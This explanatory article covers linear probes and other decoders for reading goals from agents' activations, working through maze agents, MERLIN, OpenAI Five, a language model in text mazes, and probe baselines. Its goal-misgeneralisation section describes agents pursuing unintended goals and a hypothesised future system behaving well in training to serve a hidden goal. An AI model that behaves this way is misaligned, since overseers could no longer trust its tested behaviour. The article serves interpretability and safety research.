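# Linear probes for goal representations in agent activations

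## What is a linear probe, and what counts as a goal inside an agent?

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a neural network's internal activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed the method for studying image-recognition networks. Researchers in language processing were developing the same idea at about that time, according to the review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). Researchers have since applied probes to trained agents, which are systems that act in an environment. In this work, the predicted property is often a goal, which can mean the place the agent is heading for, its current task, or the result it is about to bring about.

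### A maze agent

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. At each step the network received an image of the maze and produced a move. Reaching the cheese earned a reward, and the training algorithm adjusted the network's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In one version, the cheese was in the upper right corner of every training maze.

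An agent's policy is the function that turns what it observes into its next action. Here the policy is the trained network. To get from an image to a move, the network computes layers of intermediate numbers called activations. The maze network computes them afresh from every image. A recurrent network also carries some activations from one step to the next as a form of memory, called its hidden state. The numbers in a layer have no labels to show which of them, if any, relate to the cheese.

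### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of the maze network carries the rough location of the cheese, say which quarter of the maze it is in. The researcher runs the agent through many mazes with the cheese in different places. (In the training mazes the answer would always be "upper right", and there would be nothing to predict.) At every step the researcher records the layer's activations as a vector h, together with the correct quarter as a label. The probe has one weight vector w_k for each class k, of the same length as h, and one number b_k, the bias. From these it computes a score for each class, the logit:

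l_k = w_k · h + b_k

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

Logits of 2, 0, 0 and −1 for the four quarters give probabilities of about 0.76, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04, so the probe predicts the first quarter. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability given to the correct class y. In this example, −ln p_y is 0.28 if the first quarter is correct and 3.28 if the last one is. To predict a quantity such as the number of steps to the cheese, the probe uses linear regression instead of a classifier.

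Training changes only the probe's weights and biases, while the network stays frozen. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, which measure the temperature at many places without altering it. They also note that fitting such a classifier is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

A probe should be tested on levels not used in its training. Consecutive steps in one maze look almost alike, so a probe tested on steps from its training mazes could score well by recognising the maze. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. They trained probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. Their smallest probes took the 32 activations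 at one grid square and predicted one of five classes. These probes have only 160 weights, excluding bias terms, which leaves little room for memorising.

There are two reasons to restrict the probe to a weighted sum, even though a more flexible classifier could extract more. First, a flexible classifier may work out the answer itself from raw material in the activations. Second, a linear probe tests whether information is in a form that is easy to use. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the image file's bytes. The bytes contain more information, but a person could recognize the lion quickly only from the picture. Similarly, a network's later layers can rearrange information about the input but cannot add to it. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 77% to 51% across six successive blocks of equal width. *Use and usability*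 (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields speak of representation, calls this kind of form a "usable format". Its example is the retina, whose signals contain the identity of a seen object, but the brain must process them much further before a linear decoder could read it.

### Scoring a probe

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. With n equally common classes, chance is 1/n, or 25% for the four quarters of the maze.

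Chance accuracy can be very low when a decoder has to predict several moves in a row. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes and tried to decode its next moves from its activations. With four options per move, the probability of guessing N moves correctly is 0.25^N, or about 0.1% for five moves. Their best decoder for that length, a small transformer rather than a linear probe, got 7.3% of the five-move sequences entirely right. That is a poor forecast, but about 75 times better than guessing, although uniform guessing is a lenient baseline if the agent tends to walk in straight lines.

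A different problem is that unequal class sizes make accuracy misleading. A 15×15 grid has 225 squares, one of which is the goal. A probe that labels every square "not the goal" is 99.6% accurate but never identifies the goal. Opitz (2024) writes in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that accuracy is strictly tied to how often each class occurs in the particular dataset.

The usual remedy scores each class separately. Precision P_k is the share of the probe's predictions of class k that are right, and recall R_k is the share of the true members of class k that the probe finds. Their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low, is the F1 score of the class, and macro F1 is the plain average over all n classes:

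F1_k = 2 P_k R_k / (P_k + R_k)

macro F1 = (1/n) Σ_k F1_k

In the Sokoban study, each square's label is one of four directions, or NEVER if no box will leave it again. Most squares are labeled NEVER. If 90% are, a probe that always predicts NEVER has an accuracy of 90%, but its macro F1 is only 0.19, because its F1 is 0.95 for NEVER and 0 for each direction. Bush and colleagues reported macro F1 for this reason. With five classes, random guessing scores at most 0.2.

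A second formula, also called macro F1, averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz notes that the two formulas' results can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the second formula gives overly high scores to classifiers that heavily favour some classes, and they recommend the average of per-class scores given above.

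Neither version shows what kind of mistakes a probe makes. Arghal and colleagues used a probe with one hidden layer to decode the contents of each grid square. Its recall for the goal square was between 83% and 99%, but its precision was low because it also marked neighbouring squares as the goal. The probe could therefore decode the goal's approximate location from the activations, which a single number would not have shown.

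### Where the labels come from

A probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on, so "goal" in a result means only what the researchers labelled as a goal. Studies of agents use three kinds of label.

The target location is the place that the agent gets a reward for reaching. The label comes from the simulator, which stores the coordinates of the cheese. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (2018) describes a decoder that predicts the goal's direction and distance from an agent's memory, in 16 × 22 bins. The decoder is penalized more the farther its predicted probability lies from the true bin. It had a hidden layer, so it was not linear. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) reports a linear classifier trained on agents' hidden states in mazes, also with labels from the simulator, but it predicted the agent's own position.

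The objective is whichever of several possible goals the agent is currently pursuing, and its label comes from the task the agent was set. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained a network to predict the actions of expert agents that visit coloured squares in a prescribed order. The training data did not state the order, but the experimenters had set the tasks, so they could label every step with the current subgoal. Linear probes identified the correct subgoal with growing confidence as an episode went on and the expert's moves revealed more. These labels are valid only if the agent is doing the task it was set.

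An intended outcome is a future state that the agent's present computation is directed at. Simulators don't store intentions, so researchers use what the agent later did as a substitute. For example, the Sokoban labels record the direction in which the next box will leave each square, which Bush and colleagues could determine only after watching the whole episode. This substitution is reasonable for a competent agent, but it mislabels the early steps when the agent changes its plan halfway, because they are labeled with a route the agent had not yet chosen.

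### Input, belief and directing state

Even a correctly labelled goal can play different roles in a network. It may just be part of the input. The language model in the grid mazes receives a text drawing of the whole grid with the goal marked, and the maze agent receives an image that shows the cheese. It is therefore not surprising that their activations contain some trace of the goal's location.

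It may also be a belief, in the minimal sense of an internal record of how things are that can be right or wrong, such as that the cheese is in the lower left. Or it may be a state that directs action, so that the agent goes to the lower left but would go elsewhere if the state were different. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the distinction with a thermostat that represents the current temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. He argues that the difference matters greatly for safety, since a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has war as its goal. He also thinks that probing suits belief-like states and does not obviously extend to goals. Training a probe requires knowing the right answers in advance, and those are far easier to get for facts about the world than for a system's goals.

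Results from Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that a subgoal can be decoded from layers where steering the network is less effective. Their probes could decode the subgoal from the middle layers through the last one, but the small linear modules they inserted to steer the network towards a chosen subgoal worked best near the middle.

An internal state can direct an agent's behaviour without involving any planning. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) reserves the phrase "planning towards internally-represented goals" for a policy that consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. This is a stronger condition than having a state that directs behaviour, and a probe's success does not establish that an agent meets it.

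A goal is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations, on held-out data, better than a stated baseline. The policy uses the goal if changing the information about the goal inside the network, with the rest held fixed, changes the agent's behaviour to match.

The pair resembles the philosopher Harding's two criteria for representation in language models, the Information Criterion and the Use Criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses both.

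### Goal misgeneralisation

Much of the interest in reading goals from activations comes from goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant the reward to teach. The maze agent is a standard case. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and ran to the upper right corner. The reward had been correct in training, but the cheese was in that corner in every training maze, so reaching the cheese and reaching the corner earned the same reward.

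Goal misgeneralisation is different from plain incompetence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which was incompetence. It showed goal misgeneralisation when it was paired with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, because it followed that bot skilfully and collected one penalty after another.

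Langosco and colleagues make the distinction formal by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what an agent did. One treats it as the work of an agent pursuing some reward function R, the other as the output of a mere device, a fixed policy d:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the prior weight given to each reward function or device. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, this test gave a policy that walked to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, and one that got stuck a probability of 0.07. In large environments, the sums quickly become intractable.

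In the training mazes, the goals "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" produce the same moves, so watching the agent there can't show which one it learned. Changing the mazes can, but only if someone thinks of the right change. In a platform game where the coin was always by the wall at the right-hand end, Langosco and colleagues had to add a wall the agent could walk through to test whether it had learned to go to the wall or just to go right. The agent walked through it all 114 times. Ngo and colleagues add that greater capability may make the problem worse, since an agent that predicts consequences better will pursue the wrong goal more effectively. They also warn that a future system might behave well in training because doing so serves some other goal, in which case behavioural tests would mislead. Reading the goal directly from the activations could in principle expose either problem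 before deployment.

However, the agent may have no such goal to read. Both definitions of goal misgeneralisation concern behaviour, and Shah and colleagues state that theirs does not require an internal representation of a goal. A mouse that only had a habit of turning up and right at junctions would often end up in the same corner.

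## What have probes read about the targets and intentions of trained agents?

Researchers have decoded target locations, current objectives and future events from the activations of several kinds of agent, including a maze explorer with an external memory, agents that play a video game as a team, a language model that walks through text mazes, and networks trained on recordings of experts. Most of these studies used decoders with hidden layers rather than linear probes. Many also lack an observation baseline (the same probe trained on the agent's raw input instead of its activations), which makes their scores harder to interpret.

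### A goal the agent cannot see

Decoding a goal's location is more informative when the goal is out of view, because the information must then come from the agent's memory. DeepMind researchers created this situation in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, the 2018 paper that introduced the MERLIN agent.

MERLIN explored randomly generated 3D mazes, which it saw in first person. The largest had up to seven rooms on a 15×15 grid. Each time the agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and the simulator moved it to a random place. The goal stayed where it was for the 90-second episode, so an agent that remembered its location could return quickly. MERLIN averaged 24 visits per episode in these large mazes. Professional game testers averaged 19, and two comparison agents, trained end to end on reward, averaged 11 each.

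MERLIN's memory-based predictor compresses each observation into 200 numbers and stores them in memory. It later retrieves the entries that best match the current situation. It learns by predicting observations and future reward. A separate policy network receives the compressed observation and reads from the memory independently.

The researchers trained a decoder with one hidden layer of 256 units on the predictor's activations, including what the predictor had just retrieved from memory. The decoder's average error was 1.67 grid units, counting horizontal and vertical distance together. Always guessing the centre of the grid would give an error of about 7.5 units if goals were equally likely everywhere. The error shrank as the agent visited the goal more times. Decoding was less accurate from the image encoder, which processes the current view, and from the comparison agents' hidden states.

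The image-encoder result makes it unlikely that the decoder found the goal in the current image. It is weaker than a full observation baseline because the encoder's output may omit details of the image. It also covers only one image at a time, and a decoder with access to every image from the episode might have worked out the goal's location without MERLIN's memory.

MERLIN's memory therefore contained the goal's rough location, but it is less clear whether or how the policy used it. The researchers had blocked the policy's training signal from reaching the predictor, so the predictor stored the location because it helped with prediction. Removing the memory harmed the agent's performance, but this also removed everything else stored there.

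One test in the same paper used a truly linear probe. The agent first saw two objects, one in each arm of a T-shaped maze, and then collected apples in a corridor for some time. When it returned to the maze, closed doors hid the objects, and a glass case held a copy of one of them. The agent earned a reward for choosing the arm with the matching object. Logistic regression on the predictor's memory reads identified the correct arm almost perfectly.

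The researchers dropped the episodes in which the agent did not reach the goal, so in the remaining episodes the agent always chose the correct arm. The probe may therefore have picked up either the target location or the agent's upcoming choice, and only the failed episodes could have separated the two.

MERLIN's activations also contained its current objective. In another task, the agent received a written instruction to fetch an object of a certain colour from a room of a certain colour. The instruction disappeared after five steps, but decoders with a small hidden layer could recover the right one of 91 possible combinations at any later point in the episode. Since the agent could no longer see the instruction, this information too must have come from its internal state.

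### Predicting attacks in Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's buildings. Games last about 40 minutes on average. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019, controlled each character with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. It learned by playing against itself, and its design did not separate long-term plans from individual actions. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) investigated whether the LSTMs' hidden state nevertheless contained information about what the team would do later.

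Their decoders were multi-layer neural networks. They predicted events such as the destruction of a building or a character's arrival in some region of the map. The label for each event rises as the event approaches:

y_t = max(γ y_{t+1}, x_t)

Here x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. An event T steps away has the label γ^T. The agent took about 7.5 steps per second, so the label is about 0.47 when the event is 90 seconds away, 0.61 at 60 seconds and 0.78 at 30 seconds. A threshold turns the decoder's output into a yes-or-no prediction.

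OpenAI Five trained on slices of play only 34 seconds long. Many events happened after a slice ended, so their true labels were not available. Raiman and colleagues replaced the missing labels with the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice, discounted back to earlier steps. Reinforcement learning uses the same method to estimate future reward.

The researchers tested the decoders on 1,000 games of self-play and report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. They plot recall and F1 over training but do not state the values. The scores for the team's own objectives peaked after about 10,000 versions of the network, while those for the enemy's objectives were still improving at version 56,000.

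Two examples come from games against the champions, a team called OG. In one, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to carry it out. In the other, they predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy's base, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy character came to defend the tower.

It is hard to tell how much of this reflects planning. Raiman and colleagues did not report a decoder trained only on the game observations, which include the positions of characters and buildings. Five characters walking towards a tower are a good sign of an attack. The lead times are also generous because the researchers measured them from the earliest correct prediction, so a decoder that raised many false alarms could still have long lead times.

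Some of the other decoders predicted which buildings the enemy would destroy and whether a character was about to die. In one sequence, the predicted risk of death rose while enemies chased a character, who then narrowly escaped. OpenAI Five was presumably not trying to lose its buildings or get its characters killed, so its hidden state evidently contained forecasts of likely events. A decoded attack may also be a forecast rather than a decision to attack.

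### A language model's map of a maze

The grid-maze study by Arghal and colleagues is the clearest recent attempt to decode both a target and a plan. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, moved through mazes ranging from 7×7 to 15×15 squares. It reasoned in writing before each move and received the updated maze afterward.

The researchers recorded activations at three tokens (units of text, here often single symbols) just before the reasoning and three just after it. They took the activations from layers 7, 15 and 23 of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of the model reads and adds to. These tokens come after the maze in the text and are the same in every prompt, so any information about the goal in their activations must come from the model's processing of the maze.

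Each probe took the activation vector h and one square's coordinates, [h, x, y], as input and classified that square as agent, goal, wall, open, or padding (for squares beyond the edge of a smaller maze). Repeating this for every square produced a decoded map, which the researchers call a cognitive map.

On 11×11 mazes, a probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units was up to 75.7% accurate before the reasoning. The paper gives 39.1% for the linear probe in the same setting, but a conference poster by Arghal and colleagues gives 31.6% and lists 39.1% for 15×15 mazes. The gap between the two probes is large in both versions, and the researchers conclude that the model encodes the maze non-linearly.

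The accuracy of 75.7% is less impressive than it looks. The recall figures on the poster imply that about half of the squares in the 11×11 mazes were walls, so always answering "wall" would score about 50%. The linear probe scored lower than this because the researchers duplicated examples of the rarer classes to make all classes equally common in training. Walls also form the outer edge of the example mazes in the prompt. If this was true of every maze, a flexible probe could have labelled 40 of the 121 squares correctly from their coordinates alone.

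The results for the goal square are more informative. The hidden-layer probe tended to mark neighbouring squares as the goal, most of all in 15×15 mazes, where only 7% of its "goal" labels were correct, which implies about 12 marked squares per maze. The single most probable square was the exact goal in about 80% of 7×7 mazes and in 40% or fewer of 15×15 mazes. Even in the largest mazes, however, the average error was less than two squares. Always guessing the centre would be wrong by about 6.5 squares on average if goals were equally likely anywhere inside the outer wall.

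### Why the linear probe failed

The linear probe's low score is weak evidence that the encoding is non-linear, because the probe could hardly have succeeded in any case. Its score for class k at the square (x, y) is:

l_k = w_k · h + u_k x + v_k y + b_k

The activation vector h is the same for every square of a given maze. Consider how far "goal" is ahead of "open":

l_goal − l_open = (w_goal − w_open) · h + (u_goal − u_open) x + (v_goal − v_open) y + (b_goal − b_open)

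Changing h raises or lowers this difference by the same amount on every square, so it cannot change which squares have the largest difference. With only these two classes, the most goal-like square would therefore be the same in every maze. For example, if (9, 3) looks more like the goal than (3, 9) in one maze, it does so in every maze, even when the goal is at (3, 9).

A probe with five classes has slightly more freedom. It divides the maze into regions with straight borders, and h can shift those borders without rotating them. But to enclose a small area around the goal, the probe would have to assign different classes to the areas on each side of it, such as "wall" to everything on the left and "open" to everything on the right, which would mislabel most of the maze.

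The same failure would occur if the activations contained the goal's coordinates in a perfectly linear form. Suppose that g_x = p · h and g_y = q · h for some fixed vectors p and q. To mark the goal, a probe needs a score that is highest at (g_x, g_y), such as the negative squared distance:

−(x − g_x)² − (y − g_y)² = 2 g_x x + 2 g_y y − x² − y² − g_x² − g_y²

The term 2 g_x x multiplies a number obtained from the activations by a coordinate of the square. A linear probe on [h, x, y] can't compute this product because it can only add its weighted inputs. A probe with a hidden layer can approximate it, so that probe would have a large advantage even if the goal's location were encoded linearly.

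A fairer test would leave the coordinates out of the input. For example, linear regression could predict g_x and g_y directly from h, or each square could have its own linear classifier. Arghal and colleagues include one such probe in an appendix, although it predicts the length of the shortest path to the goal instead of the goal's location. The table gives its mean error in steps and its R², the share of the variation it explains.

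| Probe | Activations | Mean error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Before reasoning | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Hidden layer | Before reasoning | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| Linear | After reasoning | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| Hidden layer | After reasoning | 2.67 | 0.36 |

The probe with a hidden layer has a somewhat lower mean error, but the linear probe has a higher R². There is no gap between them like the one between the two map probes. This does not settle how the model encodes the goal's location, since distance is a different quantity.

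Distance can also be so easy to decode that a high probe score is no evidence that an agent has learned anything about it. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that, in a standard maze for a simulated robot, a non-linear probe for distance scored between 0.997 and 0.999 whether its input was the goal's plain coordinates, a random projection of them or a learned representation. The goal's position was enough to work out the distance, so any input that identified the goal was sufficient. In the language-model study the mazes varied and the scores were much lower, but part of the R² could still reflect something as simple as the size of the maze.

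### Do the agent's moves fit the decoded map?

If the decoded map reflects how the agent represents the maze, the agent's moves should make sense on that map. Arghal and colleagues tested this by computing the best moves on each decoded map, placing the agent and the goal on their most probable squares. Averaged over the five maze sizes, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. But 86.9% were optimal on the true maze, so the decoded map may fit the moves only because it resembles the true maze.

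Cases where the two maps disagree are a better test. Of the moves that were wrong on the true maze, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers take this to mean that many of the agent's errors come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But a larger share of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true maze, between 61.1% and 86.6% depending on the maze's size.

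The paper also reports no chance level to compare with the 57.9%. In an open maze, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so even a map with the goal in a random place would make many moves look optimal. When the researchers allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the true maze did. But extra candidates make more moves count as optimal, whatever the model has encoded.

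### Before and after reasoning

The map became harder to decode after the model finished reasoning. Accuracy fell from 75% to 60% on the hidden-layer probe, and recall for the goal square fell from 83% to 56%. But the model's next move became easier to decode. The best decoder, a two-layer transformer, predicted it correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, activations from before the reasoning gave better results.

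Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the maze broadly towards representing the choice of the next move. The results fit that explanation, but the model may still represent the whole map at other token positions. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it doesn't need to copy the whole map to the few positions that the researchers recorded.

The decoded sequences are also uncertain evidence of a plan. The decoder's labels were the next ten moves the agent made, but the model chose only one move per prompt and reasoned afresh each time. Later moves could be predictable simply because the maze leaves few sensible routes. The researchers checked whether the decoder was solving the maze by itself. They argue that if it was, larger decoders should do consistently better, but a four-layer decoder did not consistently beat the two-layer one.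 With only 3,000 training trajectories, though, a larger decoder might also have done worse by overfitting. A decoder trained on the text of the maze would have been a more direct check.

Besides decoding, the researchers ran a preliminary activation patching experiment, in which they replaced chosen activations with those the network computed on another input. They used pairs of 7×7 mazes that differed in the position of the goal or the agent. No move was optimal in both mazes of a pair, and the unpatched model chose an optimal move in each. If the model relied on the patched activations to choose its move, copying them from one run to the other should have changed the move.

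Patching a single layer (7, 15 or 23) never changed the model's move in 456 runs, either at the maze tokens or at the positions where the researchers had trained their probes. Patching all layers at once changed the move, but only at the maze tokens or at the last token before the answer. In a control with pairs that called for the same move, the model kept its move in all 144 runs, so patching did not simply disrupt the model.

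The all-layer result is close to inevitable, because replacing all the activations at the maze tokens is almost the same as giving the model the other maze, and replacing all of them at the last token is almost the same as copying the other answer. The single-layer result is more interesting because a probe at layer 15 could locate the goal approximately, yet replacing that layer's activations at the same positions had no effect on the move. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the relevant information is spread over many layers. They did not patch groups of neighbouring layers, which might have narrowed down where the model uses it.

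### Subgoals inferred from an expert's moves

Kobayashi and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on experts' moves in a grid world, and it also learned to predict what the experts would observe next. The network had to infer the goal, whereas in the language-model mazes the goal was part of the input. The grid world was a 7×7 board with eight coloured squares, and each task consisted of six stops. The colours came in four fixed pairs, and the researchers treated each pair as one subgoal.

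Linear probes for the current subgoal were about 30% accurate in the early layers and about 50% accurate around the middle of the network. Random guessing among four subgoals would be 25% accurate, but a stricter baseline is possible because each subgoal in the training tasks was followed by one of only two others. A probe that could identify only the last completed subgoal would therefore be right 25% of the time during the first subgoal and half of the time after that. If all three subgoals in a task take equally long, its overall accuracy would be about 42%.

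Perfect accuracy was not possible either, since an expert's first moves often fit more than one subgoal. Averaging accuracy over all steps hides this ambiguity, so the probes' growing confidence during an episode is better evidence that the network kept updating its estimate of the subgoal from the expert's moves.

At this stage the decoded subgoal is a belief about someone else's goal. It can become a state that directs action when the network's predicted moves control an agent. Kobayashi and colleagues used their steering modules to test how well a subgoal could direct the network. Each subgoal g has its own module, which changes the activations e at one layer:

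e ← e + U_g e

The researchers switched on the module for the correct subgoal and changed modules whenever the subgoal changed. The network then completed tasks with 12 coloured squares, twice as many as in training, in an order that the training tasks never contained.

The modules worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could decode the subgoal up to the last layer. (An appendix reports some decline near the output in networks trained for more than 100,000 steps.) Kobayashi and colleagues explain that the network needs several layers to turn a subgoal into a move, and a module inserted late leaves too few. The layer with the best probe is therefore not necessarily the best place to intervene.

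In a further experiment, the researchers trained the modules without subgoal labels. An additional network learned to generate each module from a short code, to control a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers collected codes that had been active when the robot reached a certain colour, then applied them mid-episode in new layouts. The robot reached the chosen colour in 36% of cases, compared with 23% without the intervention. For a pair of colours that never followed each other in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. The codes clearly influenced where the robot went, but it often failed to reach the chosen colour.

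These interventions show that the network can act on a subgoal supplied from outside, but not that it normally uses the information found by the probes, because the modules were trained separately and may change the activations in other ways. A more direct test is to alter the activations along the probes' own weight vectors, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent.

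## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the agent's own computation?

A probe may predict a goal correctly because the agent's network worked the goal out, because the goal was visible in the input, or because the probe learned during its own training to work it out from other information. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a 2019 blog post, points out that a classifier can learn to recognise objects in a camera's photos even though the camera itself has not learned to recognise them. Researchers use baselines and control tasks to separate these contributions, but none of these methods rules out every alternative explanation.

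### Why a visible target is easy to decode

Suppose that the first layer of an untrained network multiplies the input x by a matrix W of random numbers:

h = W x

If h has at least as many entries as x, there is almost certainly a matrix M that undoes the multiplication, so that x = M h. Any weighted sum of the inputs is then also a weighted sum of the activations:

w · x = w · (M h) = (Mᵀ w) · h

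If a linear probe can find the cheese in the raw image, an exactly equivalent probe can therefore find it in this layer, even though the network has learned nothing.

Real networks also apply non-linear functions, which could map two different inputs to the same activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that this almost never happens in standard transformer language models. The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' last-token activations as a function of the network's weights. Under the paper's assumptions, this function is so smooth that it is zero either for all weights or only for a vanishingly small set of them. The first case is impossible because, for any two different prompts, the researchers could construct weights that produce different activations. Randomly initialised weights therefore give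 different prompts different activations with probability one, and this remains true after any finite number of gradient-descent steps.

"Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible" reports that in about 5 billion comparisons between prompts, no two had the same last-token activations. The paper also gives an algorithm for reconstructing a prompt from one layer's activations at all token positions. On GPT-2 Small, the algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error.

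If a language-model agent receives a maze as text, its last-token activations almost certainly differ for each position of the goal, even before training. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that probes on such models don't fail because of missing information. But different activations can still be hard for a probe to tell apart. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' last-token activations was 0.001. Their proof also doesn't cover every network. An image-based agent, for example, can lose details if one of its layers keeps only the largest value in each patch.

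### The observation baseline

The most direct test is to train the same probe on the agent's raw input and compare its accuracy with that of the probe trained on activations. If the two probes do equally well, the activations offer a linear probe no advantage over the input. If the probe on the activations does better, the network has put the goal into a form that is easier for a linear probe to extract.

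How much a given gap means depends on the room that the baseline leaves. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) handles this problem for the majority-class baseline, which always predicts the most common label. It reports the share of the possible improvement that a probe achieves:

recovery = (acc − maj) / (1 − maj)

An accuracy of 96% gives a recovery of 0.92 if the most common label makes up half of the data, but only 0.2 if that label makes up 95%. The same calculation works with the observation baseline's accuracy in place of that label's share, maj.

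The baseline also needs the right input. A single observation is too little for an agent with memory, such as MERLIN. The size of the visible area matters too. In the Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues, the baseline improved considerably when it received a 3×3 patch of the board instead of one square, although the probes on the activations still performed much better.

A linear probe can be much more accurate on an agent's activations than on its observations even if the agent has learned nothing about the goal. For example, an observation might have two entries, where a is 1 if the target is in the left half of the board and b is 1 if the agent is in the left half. To predict whether they are in the same half, a probe must answer yes for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and no for (0, 1) and (1, 0), which no linear probe on a and b can do. A layer of non-linear units with random weights can map these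 four cases to four points in a space with more dimensions. Unless those points lie in one plane, a linear probe can label them in any way, so it beats the observation baseline by using combinations of the inputs that the agent did not learn.

### The untrained-network baseline

To check whether a probe's accuracy depends on what the network has learned, researchers train the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) did this for the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, without the search that the full program adds. The network is a 15-layer transformer with one token position per chess square. The paper used 22,500 puzzles, each with a single best line of play, that this network solved and a smaller one did not.

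The probe predicted the square on which the player's next move would land, after the current move and the opponent's reply. It computes a score for each square y from the activations h_y at that square and the activations h_1 at the square where the current move lands:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1) + b

U and V are learned matrices. The probe is bilinear rather than linear because it multiplies activations with each other. After layer 12 it was right in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% on the randomly initialised copy. Uniform guessing among 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time, so the probe found something useful even in a random network, but most of its accuracy depended on what the network had learned.

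In language tasks, a probe can be almost as accurate on a partly random network as on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the first layer and 96.3% accurate on a version with random recurrent weights but trained word embeddings. A word's part of speech can usually be predicted from the word alone, so a probe can do well on a network that only passes the word on. Probing for a target the agent can see is more like this case than like probing for a chess move two turns ahead.

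An untrained network can also be too weak a baseline. Random layers mix up the input, so after many of them a linear probe may recover less information than it could from the input itself. A trained network that had learned only to keep the board linearly readable would then give higher probe accuracy than its untrained copy, without computing any future move. In Leela, probe accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer up to layer 12, which suggests that the network was doing more than preserving the board.

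The untrained copy should process observations recorded from the trained agent. If it acted by itself, it would wander and produce different observations and labels. But a competent agent may spend most of its time in a few situations, which makes the labels in its recorded play easier to predict. *When Does Reward Teach State?* therefore also tests a probe on random play.

### Comparing layers

As in ResNet-50, accuracy that rises from one layer to the next is evidence that the network itself is making the information easier to extract. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) compared probe accuracy across the layers of an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. The linear probes were trained to detect nine patterns of pieces that human players consider important. One set of probes took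 the raw board as input, which provided an observation baseline.

Probes detected a pattern best in the network's final layers if it was enough to win the game immediately, and in the middle layers if it would help only later. This makes sense if the final layers mostly prepare the next move.

A difference in accuracy between layers can also come from the probe. Hewitt and Liang found slightly higher part-of-speech tagging accuracy on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%. But the first layer is closer to the input words, so it may be easier for a probe to identify individual words there and memorise their usual tags. Checking this requires a measure of how much a probe can memorise.

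### Probe size and control tasks

A linear probe on d activations can fit any labels for up to d + 1 different activation vectors, unless the vectors lie in a special position (three points on one line, for instance). A probe with a hidden layer can memorise more labels, and it is hard to say in advance how small it must be to prevent memorisation.

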